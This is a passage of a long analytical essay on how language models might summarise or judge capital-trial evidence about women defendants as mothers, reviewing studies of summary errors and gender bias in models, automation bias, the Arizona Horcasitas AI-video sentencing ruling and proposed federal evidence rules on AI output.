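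All 11 models did very badly on this task. Ruan and colleagues combined precision and recall into a single score out of 100, and the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 7.9. GPT-4o got 6.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 0.9. The task was the hardest of the 11 in the benchmark.

Those scores exaggerate how bad the statements were. A model got full credit for an item only if its version and the lawyer's contained exactly the same information. The prompt asked for an "unbiased narrative" and did not include the checklist, which called for facts that would help the court see the parent more favourably, so a model could lose points for being neutral. Ruan and colleagues also give two figures for the average length of the transcripts in a case, about 70,000 tokens and about 187,000. If the larger figure is right, a model limited to 128,000 tokens could not have read the average case in full.

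The models were also from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher. A more lasting worry is that, across all the tasks, the models' answers covered more than 67% of the checklist items but contained much that did not match the experts' versions. A lawyer in a hurry could easily mistake such a summary for a complete and reliable one.

### Who said it and who did it

About a fifth of the Llama 3.3 summaries that Ramnath and colleagues examined presented a speaker's claim as fact. The researchers tested whether stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could catch errors by checking the summaries against the conversations. They gave each model a definition of one type of error, some examples, and a summary to check sentence by sentence.

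Ramnath and colleagues measured the results by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries that the checker flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. On remarks credited to the wrong speaker, GPT-5 scored 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73%. On claims presented as true, GPT-5 scored 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 57%. On changes of meaning, which include turning a question into a statement, GPT-5 scored 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52%, both close to guessing. The researchers suspect that their human annotators were stricter than the models about what counts as a change of meaning.

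A score of 71% is less useful than it may sound. Suppose 10 of every 100 summaries credit a remark to the wrong speaker, and the checker is right about 71% of both the faulty and the sound summaries. It would catch about seven of the ten and wrongly flag about 26 of the other 90. That might be acceptable if a person reviewed every flag, but the three errors it missed would remain.

Both models were more than a year old by the end of 2026, and later ones may be better at this. A trial is a harder test in some ways, because it has many more speakers than these two-person chats and each side's lawyers want the jury to accept their version of events. Court reporters identify the speakers, which should help, but long stretches of questioning are marked only "Q" and "A", and the questioning lawyer's name may be pages back.

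A model may misidentify whose conduct a speaker is describing, even when it is clear who is speaking. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, found this problem when a model read records from a large Canadian child-welfare agency. They asked Llama 3.1 whether each of 6,031 caseworker notes about 100 families showed progress on a goal in the family's plan, such as a particular man learning to control his anger. One of the researchers read all the notes and answered the same question.

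Cohen's kappa measures agreement between the model and the researcher, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 for cases lasting up to 145 days, 0.40 for those lasting 233 to 387 days, and 0.47 for the longest cases. The notes were about the same length in all the groups, so note length alone does not explain the lower agreement in longer cases. In those cases, new problems often replaced the original plan as the focus, and the model counted notes about these problems as progress on the old goals. For cases of 233 to 387 days, it answered "yes" to 47% of the notes that the researcher considered irrelevant.

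Some of the errors occurred because the researchers had removed names to protect the families. When a plan required a particular person to do something, the model counted any note in which anybody did it. The human reader could usually tell from pronouns and context which parent a note was about. In a capital case, a model making the same mistake could attribute a husband's violence to the defendant, or credit her with care that her sister gave.

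Llama 3.1 also missed relevant notes when it did not recognise a hospital's acronym or a mental-health term. A larger, newer model might well recognise them, since the version Moon and colleagues used has only 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024. They chose it because it could run on local computers without sending the families' records elsewhere. Lawyers with confidential case files may face the same restriction, and their model could then be much weaker than the best one available.

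Some notes were too hard for the human reader as well. One family's goal was for the parents to work with a mediator, but they argued so often that the caseworker reluctantly mediated, which was not part of the job. The researcher could not decide whether this counted as progress, and took such questions to two colleagues at the agency. A stronger model might recognise the difficulty, but it could not look up the answer, because that depends on how social workers understand the goal.

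### Custody for a parent with a fault

In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked models to make a decision that depends on how good a parent someone is. They described a divorcing Czech couple, Adam and Eve, who had two children, full-time jobs and similar incomes. They then gave one parent a fault, such as heavy drinking, and asked what percentage of their time the children should spend with each parent. A second version of the story called the couple Parent1 and Parent2.

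The researchers gave each version to each of four models (Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano) 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers out of 2,880. The table shows the average percentage of the children's time that the four models proposed giving the parent with the fault.

| Fault | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical depression, treated | 47.4 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 48.6 |
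| Injecting heroin | 15.0 | 12.9 | 18.6 | 16.1 |
| Heavy drinking | 30.2 | 32.5 | 28.4 | 30.1 |
| Large secret debts | 48.1 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 48.6 |
| Computer games most of the night | 39.4 | 43.5 | 40.6 | 41.9 |
| Repeatedly injuring the children | 2.6 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Repeatedly injuring the other parent | 22.2 | 39.4 | 25.4 | 24.7 |
| Cutting the children off from friends | 35.9 | 45.0 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
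| Moving the children away without consent | 43.2 | 63.5 | 46.1 | 59.2 |

Eve got more time than Adam for every fault except heroin use, but her name doesn't explain the whole difference. In the story, Eve and her counterpart Parent2 had taken parental leave and looked after the children full time, which is a reasonable ground for giving that parent more time. When the fault was moving the children away, Parent2 got 13 percentage points more time than Parent1, while Eve got 20 points more than Adam, so the names added about seven points. The comparison is imperfect because a model may have guessed that the parent who took leave was the mother.

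The most surprising figures may be partly a recording error. Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently proposed that the children spend 67.9% of their time with Eve if she repeatedly injured Adam, and 60% if she cut the children off from their friends. The figures for Parent2 were 30% and 38.4%. Subtracting Eve's figures from 100% gives 32.1% and 40%, very close to those for Parent2. This would happen if the model gave the two parents' shares in a different order and the program recorded Adam's share as Eve's.

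The same mistake could partly explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 appears to give Eve 66.6% of the children's time in the scenario where she regularly left them bruised. Harašta and colleagues mostly did not keep the models' full answers, so this is hard to check. If the figure is right, the recommendation is alarming. For the other three models, the average difference between Eve and Adam across the nine faults ranged from about three to eight points. The researchers ran no significance tests and call their results preliminary.

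Any leniency towards mothers also had exceptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a heroin-using Eve 5.3% of the children's time, compared with 19.4% for a heroin-using Adam. Parent2 got 10%, which was also less than Parent1 did, so the name again explains only part of the difference.

The study differs greatly from a capital trial. The prompt presented each fault as an established fact, with no witness to doubt and no opposing lawyer. It also required clear percentages, so the models could list uncertainties but could not decline to rank the parents. Parenting quality is a proper question for the court in a custody dispute, but usually not in the trial of a woman accused of shooting a colleague.

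### The same act by a man or a woman

A similar difference between the sexes appears when the misconduct doesn't involve children. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 short accounts in which the narrator describes treating someone badly and asks whether this was reasonable. In one, the narrator has spent money that a couple had set aside to feed their bees. Each account had two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

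The researchers gave both versions to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and had Gemini 3 Pro rate all the replies, including its own. In conflicts between partners, the replies blamed male narrators entirely more often than female narrators, with an average gap of 23 percentage points. GPT-5.4 did so in 90% of its replies to men and 68% of its replies to women. Replies to women also devoted a larger share of their text to sympathy. When GPT-5.4 rated the replies instead, the differences ran in the same direction in 97.5% of the comparisons. Three human annotators who compared 200 pairs of replies also broadly agreed with the ratings.

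But changing the narrator's sex in these stories also changed the sex of the wronged partner, so the models may have been reacting to the sex of the victim. In a separate set of stories about public and workplace disputes, where only the narrator's sex changed, the average difference in full blame was about six points, and for GPT-5.4 it was under three.

More capable models were not clearly less biased. Si and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that the larger ones often differed more in how they treated men and women. Versions trained to reason at length before answering did not reliably do better. These are all small models, but the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro show that much stronger ones can have the same bias.

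The difference tended to shrink as the misconduct became more serious, and nothing in the benchmark is as serious as murder. The study also measured blame for an act the narrator admits, which is a more limited judgment than an inference about character. A model can hold a woman fully responsible for misusing the bee money without calling her a selfish person. In the experiment with Gemma 4 12B described earlier, the model attributed malice less often than people did, so models don't always judge people more harshly than humans do.

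The stories are not enough to conclude that a model would be lenient towards a woman facing a death sentence, because they contain no prosecutor trying to persuade anyone that she has failed as a woman. If the evil woman theory is right about people, a model trained on their writing might have learned the same hostility, but neither the Czech study nor this one tests whether it has.

### Softer words for women

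Moon and colleagues tested how accurately a model read child-welfare notes, but not whether it treated mothers and fathers differently. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a test for gender bias in a related kind of record, the notes that care workers write about people who need long-term care. Rickman took 617 real records, changed only the pronouns and other gendered words, and had the same model summarise both versions.

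*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* reports that Google's Gemma described men more bluntly than women, writing "he is disabled" but "she has health needs". Its summaries of men's notes also gave more attention to physical and mental health. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference on the study's measures, so using a language model does not necessarily introduce this bias.

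Gentler language could hurt a defendant in the penalty phase. Her lawyers may need the jury to understand that she was seriously ill, or that years of beatings had left her unable to cope. A summary that softened a psychiatric diagnosis to "emotional difficulties" would weaken the mitigating evidence.

### Sentencing in Chinese cases

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used the same method of changing one detail at a time to study sentencing. The researchers started with 1,100 Chinese court documents and produced 177,100 versions of the facts. They changed characteristics of the people involved, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or education, and details of procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out crimes for which Chinese law makes the changed detail relevant. They had 16 models propose a sentence for each version.

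The researchers counted a model as biased if a detail that should not matter made its sentences systematically longer or shorter. They found bias throughout, and it was stronger for personal characteristics than for other details. A model's size and release date had no significant effect on its fairness. But the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because a simple correlation across only 16 models has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant.

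A more troubling finding by Hu and colleagues is that more accurate predictions came with more bias. They treated a proposed sentence as accurate if it was close to the one the human judge had imposed. This may be because a model can come closer to human judges by learning their prejudices as well as their reasoning. If so, a model could become less fair as it gets better at predicting what a court will do.

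The study used prison sentences under Chinese law, with facts that judges had written up after deciding the cases. An American capital transcript records the arguments made before anyone has decided the case. The study is therefore evidence of how models respond to irrelevant facts about a defendant, but not of how they respond to a lawyer's insinuations.

### Models as jurors

Wu (2026) reports in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* that some lawyers have begun to rehearse their cases before simulated jurors. Wu tested 20 models as jurors, using 500 fictional American criminal cases written by GPT-5.4 and reviewed by a practising lawyer. Each model played 12 jurors, whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each juror decided a case with and without a statement from the defendant. In one case, a woman who stabbed her partner tells the jurors that she stands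 before them "as a mother" and that she feared for her child.

The defendant's statement left the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, the average verdict was slightly harsher after the defendant spoke. Some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt or thought an emotional speech did not fit the evidence.

Many of the changes could be due to chance, because a model can give different verdicts in response to the same prompt. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 gave a lighter verdict in 8.8% of comparisons and a heavier one in 9.0%, which is roughly what random variation would produce. The largest average effect was in Qwen3, whose verdicts became harsher by only about 0.6 points on a 15-point severity scale.

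The match between juror and defendant mattered more than how emotional or remorseful the statement was. Jurors tended to be more lenient after hearing a defendant whose background suited their politics. One juror played by GPT-5 mini explained, "As a mother I feel deep compassion", and found the defendant's fear for her baby credible. Defence lawyers hope for this reaction when they present a client as a good mother. But GPT-5 mini had instructions to play that juror, so the result shows how it portrays a sympathetic mother on a jury. It might read the same statement differently without the role.

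Wu did not test irrelevant or inadmissible character evidence. The defendants spoke in their own defence, no prosecutor attacked them as parents, and the jurors chose verdicts, not sentences of life or death. A direct test would use three versions of one murder case. The first would leave out a neighbour's testimony that the defendant neglected her children, the second would include it, and the third would add an instruction from the judge to disregard it. If the model's verdicts were harsher in the third version than in the first, the testimony would have influenced them despite the instruction. Researchers could run each version a thousand times, which is impossible with a human juror, to separate the effect from chance.

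### What greater ability can fix

On ContentBench, a 2026 test of how well models sort texts into categories, recent models agreed closely with the reference labels on clear-cut cases. Most of the Cornell classifier's mistakes on the bad-mother theme were also on clear-cut cases, where the passage was either off the subject or about somebody else's parenting. This is good reason to expect a current model to avoid those mistakes, though only a test on the transcripts could confirm it.

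A longer text would solve some of the other problems. Even a more capable model than GPT-3.5 could not have identified the man who dropped Jane off at school as her partner, because the snippet did not include that information. A model with the whole transcript could have looked up who the witness was.

The evidence is less encouraging where the answer depends on judgement. Researchers could train a model to match one lawyer's opinion of the passages that divided the Cornell lawyers, but that would only make it agree with that lawyer. Explaining why the lawyers disagree might be better, and a strong model may well be able to do so, but a test that scores each answer as right or wrong would give no credit for the explanation.

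A more capable model also cannot supply evidence that the lawyers never presented. If a defence lawyer failed to investigate the abuse a woman had suffered, a model could attribute every sentence to the right speaker and still produce a one-sided summary. And an accurate account of Brenda Andrew's penalty phase would have to include the prosecutor's "good mother" questions, which a reader might remember better than the witness's answers.

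The best way to find out which mistakes remain would be to run a current model on the same eight transcripts. Several prosecutors and defence lawyers would first mark the passages independently. The researchers would then score the model separately on whether a passage concerns parenting, whose parenting it describes, who makes the claim and whether the speaker endorses it. They would report the model's answers on value judgements alongside the full range of the lawyers' opinions. Researchers outside the Cornell team would need its cooperation, or would need to collect and mark their own transcripts.

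## What harm could a model's reading do, and would court rules catch it?

If a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge each asked a model about the same neighbour's testimony and got the same wrong answer, the harm could differ greatly depending on what each person did with the answer and whether anyone else saw it. Rules of evidence apply only when someone offers the answer in court, but lawyers and judges do much of their reading in private.

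### Who uses models on criminal cases?

CBS News, covering an Arizona sentencing in 2025, reported that courts had mostly limited AI to administrative tasks, legal research and case preparation. Case preparation matters most here, and it is hard to document because lawyers seldom have to disclose how they prepared.

Many of the known examples of lawyers using AI came to light through mistakes. In 2025 the district attorney of Nevada County, California, acknowledged that a prosecutor had used AI to prepare a filing with an inaccurate citation. The case was criminal but not capital, and the error concerned the law rather than the evidence. Public defenders can buy software such as JusticeText, which transcribes and searches body-camera footage and other recordings.

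The most revealing court example is a civil case. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order blocking a state law on diversity programmes. The order misquoted the law and cited declarations by people who had made none in the case. Wingate later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise information from the court's public file, and that the draft had gone out before the usual checks.

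Some judges want to know what else these tools can do. The programme for a May 2026 conference session, the Fifth Circuit's *Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026), advertised "creative ways to use generative AI" to analyse precedent and case records. The Fifth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so it hears many capital cases. The session is evidence of interest in these tools, but not that anyone has used them in a capital case.

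The clearest published use of language models on capital trial records is still the Cornell audit, in which researchers looked for biased language. There is no comparable public example of a prosecutor or judge in a capital case asking a model what kind of parent the defendant was. The harms described next are therefore predictions, based on how people use trial records and on the errors models are known to make.

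### An accusation without a speaker

Capital cases can last for decades, and the lawyers change. A lawyer who takes over an appeal may well start with a summary of each day of the trial. If one of the summaries presents a neighbour's accusation as fact, the lawyer may repeat the claim in a memo, and a colleague may copy it from the memo into a clemency application, where it looks like an established fact.

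About a fifth of the Llama 3.3 summaries discussed earlier contained an error of this kind. At that rate, a trial with 20 daily summaries would have about four with such an error. If the errors were independent, the chance that none of the 20 contained one would be about 1%. Even a model that made these errors a tenth as often would have about a one in three chance of making at least one.

Wrongly stating an accusation as fact in a summary is worse than leaving it out, because the error can harm the defendant for years, while an omission does her little harm. Anyone could catch the error by checking the transcript, but people ask for summaries to avoid reading it.

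### A search for failures

A prosecutor preparing for a penalty phase may have thousands of pages about the defendant's family, including school records and social workers' notes, along with recordings of calls from jail. Suppose the prosecutor asks a model for every occasion on which the defendant failed as a mother, and it returns 40 days when her son missed school. All 40 entries are correct, but the records cover about 2,000 school days over 11 years. Because the prosecutor asked only about failures, the list doesn't show that the boy attended 98% of the time.

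This accurate list of failures would probably do more damage than a false entry. With a false entry, the prosecutor would need a record or a witness to prove the absence it alleged, and the defence could show that the record was about a different child. To answer the accurate list, though, the defence has to search the same pages for everything it left out.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) also requires prosecutors to give the defence favourable evidence that could affect guilt or punishment. A social worker's note that the defendant walked two miles to bring her son his lunch might qualify. If the model passes over the note because it doesn't describe a parenting failure, and nobody else reads the file, the defence may never learn it exists. This is the most serious error a prosecutor's search could make, and the people who relied on the search are the ones best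 placed to notice it.

### A passage nobody flags

A defence lawyer looking for biased language can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two. At the pace of the Cornell lawyers' review, dismissing 250 would take less than seven hours, while the graduate assistants needed more than 37 hours on average to read and mark a single transcript.

A defendant can lose a legal claim if a model misses a passage. Appeal courts generally consider only the errors that lawyers raise on time. In Brenda Andrew's case, the federal panel left out one of the prosecutor's crudest remarks because her lawyers had not raised it in the state appeal. The Cornell classifier missed most of the marked bad-mother sentences. The prosecution has no reason to point out what the defence has overlooked. A later defence lawyer might find the passage, but the deadline for raising it may have passed.

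### A digest in the judge's office

The parties may not know that a judge has read an AI digest. In Mississippi, the state's lawyers could spot the errors in Judge Wingate's order because it was public and cited declarations that were not in the case file. An order saying that a defendant neglected her children would raise less suspicion, since someone at the trial probably did say so.

A model's digest may do more harm by omitting evidence than by including a false accusation. The judge may repeat a false accusation in a written opinion, where the defence can challenge it. But if the digest leaves out the beatings a woman suffered from her husband, the opinion may not mention them either, and an appeal court will often assume that the judge considered the whole record.

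A recent Arizona case that did not involve AI gives some idea of how hard it would be to challenge such a judge's preparation. The trial judge withdrew after a jury had convicted Diondra Howard of manslaughter, and a second judge took over only for sentencing. According to LAW.co's *State of Arizona v. Diondra Sharrelle Howard* (2026), the state's Supreme Court held that general sentencing law governed whether the new judge had prepared adequately, and that Howard had not shown an abuse of discretion or a due process violation. A defendant who suspected a judge of relying on a digest would probably face the same burden, without being able to see the digest.

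### Do professionals follow a wrong answer?

A model's reading does less harm if readers are sceptical of it. The experimental evidence on whether they are is mixed, and the best-known experiments do not involve language models summarising trials.

*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a computer-generated risk score meant to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Across about 1,900 cases, providing the score had little overall effect on the judges' decisions. This suggests that judges do not blindly follow such a score, at least when they receive it alongside their usual information.

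But lawyers can be influenced by much less. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German lawyers throw a pair of dice to determine how many months a prosecutor would demand for a shoplifter. The dice were secretly loaded. Lawyers who threw a total of three imposed an average of 5.3 months, and those who threw nine imposed 7.8, even though they knew that the demand came from the dice and was unrelated to the crime.

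*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested more directly whether people defer to an AI tool when it is wrong. Radiologists read breast scans shown with a suggested classification that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% with correct suggestions to about 46% with wrong ones.

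A radiologist who doubts an AI's suggestion can look again at the scan on the screen, but a law clerk with a ten-page digest of a 3,000-page transcript has to open the transcript to check it, so clerks could defer more. Lawyers on opposing sides may be more careful, because each has a strong reason to look for mistakes in the other's account. To measure lawyers' deference, researchers could plant one misattributed accusation in a summary, give lawyers the full transcript too, and count how many repeat the error in a memo.

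### *State v. Horcasitas*

In one recent case, an AI-generated video influenced a judge. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court. AI produced his face and voice, but Wales told Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that she wrote the words herself.

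The figure said at the start that it had been "recreated through AI". It called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, and told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness. Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI", and said the forgiveness felt genuine and reflected the character he had heard about that day. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that Lang then imposed 10.5 years, the maximum available because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

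On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The state had argued that the AI video of the homicide victim was reliable because Wales, his sister, was close to him and because it matched a statement he had once written. The state and the victim's family also argued that the video was clearly credited as her work, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

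The court did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video. It found the rest unreliable because it presented his sister's imagined statements as his own (Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*). The judges compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his graveside, from the capital case *State v. Rose*. Those photographs had come close to the limit, but they at least recorded a real event.

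The ruling is less convincing on how the video hurt Horcasitas. The figure in the video forgave him, and Lang remarked that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence", yet Lang imposed the maximum. A forgiving victim may have made the loss seem greater. The court admitted that the record did not show exactly how the video affected the sentence, but wrote that "there is no question it played a role". Wales told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although Bot Mutiny notes that the court's excerpt from Lang's remarks refers to it several times. According to CBS News, Lang had also received nearly 50 letters from family and friends that echoed the video's message, so he might have imposed the same sentence without the video.

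### From a video to a summary

The ruling would apply most directly to another video. At the sentencing of a mother who killed her son, for example, a relative might play an AI likeness of the boy saying that she never looked after him. The court would then hear a description of her parenting that the boy never gave, and *Horcasitas* would be a strong precedent for excluding it, at least in Arizona.

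It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to a model's summary of testimony. The Arizona judges objected that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what Pelkey himself thought. A defence lawyer could reasonably argue that a summary presenting a neighbour's accusation as fact removes a similar distance between what a witness claimed and what happened. But a summary does not imitate anyone's face or voice, and another court could easily decide that the lifelike imitation made the video unfair.

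The state would find it easier to defend the reliability of a summary, because anyone with the transcript can check what the neighbour said, whereas nobody could check what Pelkey would have said. An accurate summary would therefore survive the objection. But if a judge asked a model whether the defendant was a bad mother, nothing in the transcript could confirm the answer. Much like the video, it would be an opinion that perhaps nobody in the case had expressed, presented as though it came from the evidence.

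The ruling also gives a reason to doubt that warning labels would be enough. Everyone in the courtroom knew that AI had produced the figure, but the court wrote of the claim that it truly represented Pelkey that "No disclaimer could cure that error." The figure had presented Wales's words as Pelkey's. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same script aloud when the same judge passes sentence again, which would make clear that the words are hers. Similarly, a notice that a digest was written by AI and may contain errors would not tell the judge which statements in it came from a hostile witness.

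Horcasitas had not objected to the video, so he had to show fundamental error, a demanding test for mistakes that nobody raised at the hearing. He could meet it because the judge had praised the video in open court. A defendant whose judge reads a digest in private before the hearing may not have that advantage, because the judge need not mention the digest.

### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rule-makers have spent three years considering whether the evidence rules are adequate for AI. Under Rule 702, a lawyer who calls an expert must show that the expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, including any AI tool the expert relied on. The rule may not apply if a witness with no expertise runs the tool and tells the jury the result. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the committee's attempt to close this gap with a new Rule 707,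 which the committee published for comment in August 2025 and then revised.

The revised rule would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same statement from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Showing this would ordinarily require an expert, and the party would also have to notify the other side.

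The Cornell classifier would almost certainly fail this test. Under the committee's draft note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated a system in circumstances like those of the case, and a system nobody can explain may still qualify if studies show a low error rate. However, most of the classifier's bad-mother flags were wrong.

But Rule 707 would do little about most descriptions of a defendant as a parent. A paralegal who summarises a transcript is not giving expert testimony, so the rule might not cover a model's summary either. It would more likely cover a model's opinion that the defendant was a bad mother, but the ban on character evidence should usually keep such an opinion out of the guilt phase already. Rule 707 would not apply in a federal penalty phase, and state courts would have to adopt their own versions.

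Even in a federal court, neither this rule nor the committee's draft on deepfakes would have stopped the Pelkey video. The ordinary evidence rules do not govern sentencing hearings. The deepfake draft, Rule 901(c), deals with disputes about whether an item is genuine, and everyone knew the video was artificial. Horcasitas won on due process, which applies at sentencing regardless of the evidence rules.

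No version of Rule 707 is close to taking effect. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to seek public comment on the revised text yet, because it wanted to hear from technology experts first and was still reviewing a survey of nearly 1,000 judges (Overley (2026), *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider, among other things, whether the draft rules were necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

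The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A few commentators argued for waiting because they saw no problem to address yet. Another argument for waiting is that technology changes faster than rules. Some critics also feared that Rule 707 would make it easier to use AI evidence without a human expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". If she is right, delay leaves defendants with less protection than even an imperfect rule would give them.

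### Should AI statements count as hearsay?

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to the article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Bellin observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a person had reached that conclusion, the officer generally could not repeat it, because it would be hearsay. Under Bellin's proposal, some AI statements would still be admissible, as some human hearsay is.

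Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule was a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. That is a fair objection to relying on cross-examination, but it also supports Bellin's wish to keep the system's statement out unless there is some other reason to trust it.

Bellin's approach would suit parenting evidence better than Rule 707, because it would apply whether or not the model's statement resembled an expert's opinion. If an officer testified that, according to a model's summary of a neighbour's claim, the defendant neglected her children, the lawyer calling the officer would have to justify admitting both the model's statement and the neighbour's. But the approach relies on the hearsay rule, which, like Rule 707, would not apply in a federal penalty phase and could not stop a judge or lawyer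 from reading the summary in private.

### Policies on private use

Court policies do cover some private use. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025, the same month Wingate's clerk used Perplexity. It allows judges and staff to use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. The guidance also makes users responsible for checking the results and encourages courts to consider when to disclose that they have used AI.

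A judge who reads a model's summary of the trial record and then thinks hard about the sentence has not delegated the decision, but may still base it on what one side's witness alleged. A policy that allows models to summarise evidence but forbids them to decide cases would not address this problem.

California, which had the country's largest death row when Governor Newsom moved to empty it, has gone further than general guidance. Since 2025, its Rule 10.430 has required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a written policy. The policy must forbid staff from entering confidential information into public AI systems and require them to take reasonable steps to check the output for errors and bias. Only a separate advisory standard covers judges' work in deciding cases.

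The policy must also require disclosure, but only when a work the court gives to the public consists entirely of AI output. A judge who reads an AI digest of a penalty phase and then writes the opinion personally would not have to disclose the digest under that rule. The defendant's lawyers would not know to ask whether the digest had attributed her parents' violence to her.

Lawyers' private research is even better protected from scrutiny. Professional rules require lawyers to be competent and truthful, and courts have punished many for filing invented citations. But the law generally shields a lawyer's preparatory notes from the other side. A prosecutor's prompts and the model's resulting list of parenting failures would probably count as such notes, so the defence would see only the questions the prosecutor asked in court.

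## How can a model be used on trial evidence without judging the defendant?

Court rules cover little of what lawyers do in private, so much depends on how lawyers set up the model. The Cornell lawyers wanted the model to find passages and wanted people to interpret them. They told Wen-Yi and colleagues that they cared more about recall than precision, because they could discard irrelevant passages but would never see relevant ones the model missed.

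That preference suits a search for biased language, where a wrongly flagged passage does little harm, but it makes the number of flags meaningless. Suppose a transcript contains 16 sentences that portray the defendant as a bad mother. On a strict setting, a model finds eight of them and wrongly flags 20 others. On a looser setting, it finds 15 and wrongly flags 500. The number of flags rises from 28 to 515, though the transcript is the same. A researcher who reported 515 attacks on the defendant would mostly be reporting the effect of the setting, and it would be much worse for a prosecutor to treat the flags as 515 failings. A count should include only passages that a person has read and accepted.

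Recall is also hard to measure. Wen-Yi and colleagues caution that the lawyers' preference may partly reflect how the test worked, because it is much easier to check a highlighted passage than to establish that everything else is irrelevant. Random sampling barely helps. If a model misses eight sentences in a transcript of 25,000, a lawyer who reads 1,000 unflagged sentences at random has about a 72% chance of finding none of the eight. It would be better for someone to read a few whole transcripts, or at least the complete closing arguments, before seeing the model's output.

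### What a reviewer needs to see

The lawyers asked for more context around each passage, and an example from Wen-Yi and colleagues shows why. A prosecutor asks a witness about the defendant's demeanour. If the witness doesn't recall, the question is neutral. If the witness says the defendant looked calm, the exchange describes her emotions. If the prosecutor has just asked whether the defendant appeared to be grieving, the same question is at least borderline, even when the witness could not see her clearly.

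Questions about parenting work in the same way, so a reviewer should be able to open the transcript at the flagged passage and read what comes before and after it. Sometimes the surrounding testimony will not be enough. In one passage from the sexuality review, a witness admitted to a five-year affair with a brother's wife, and the lawyers could not tell whether the wife was the defendant. A short list of the people in the case would probably have helped more than another ten sentences of testimony.

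A prosecutor can state a fact of a crime against the defendant's own child and sneer at the defendant at the same time, so reviewers should be free to apply both the lawyers' separate category for such facts and the label for characterising the defendant. The lawyers' category is rather narrow. It would not cover the passage in which a defendant ordered her son to kill his uncle, because the victim was not her child, although the lawyers hesitated over that passage for much the same reason.

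Blind review is harder to arrange in ordinary work than it was in the audit, because a lawyer who sees only passages a model has flagged knows that all of them were flagged. To keep the review blind, a colleague would have to mix in passages the model did not flag. If the reviewer accepts almost as many of those as of the flagged ones, either the flags add little or the reviewer is finding what the task suggests should be there.

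### Twenty keywords

The keyword search in *Sex on Trial*, which comes from the same research programme, is a much simpler tool. Greenfield and Babcock chose the 20 keywords based on their experience defending women and on themes they had already found in closing arguments. A colleague exported each use of a keyword in the 48 transcripts with the 60 words on each side, and the researchers removed the false hits by hand.

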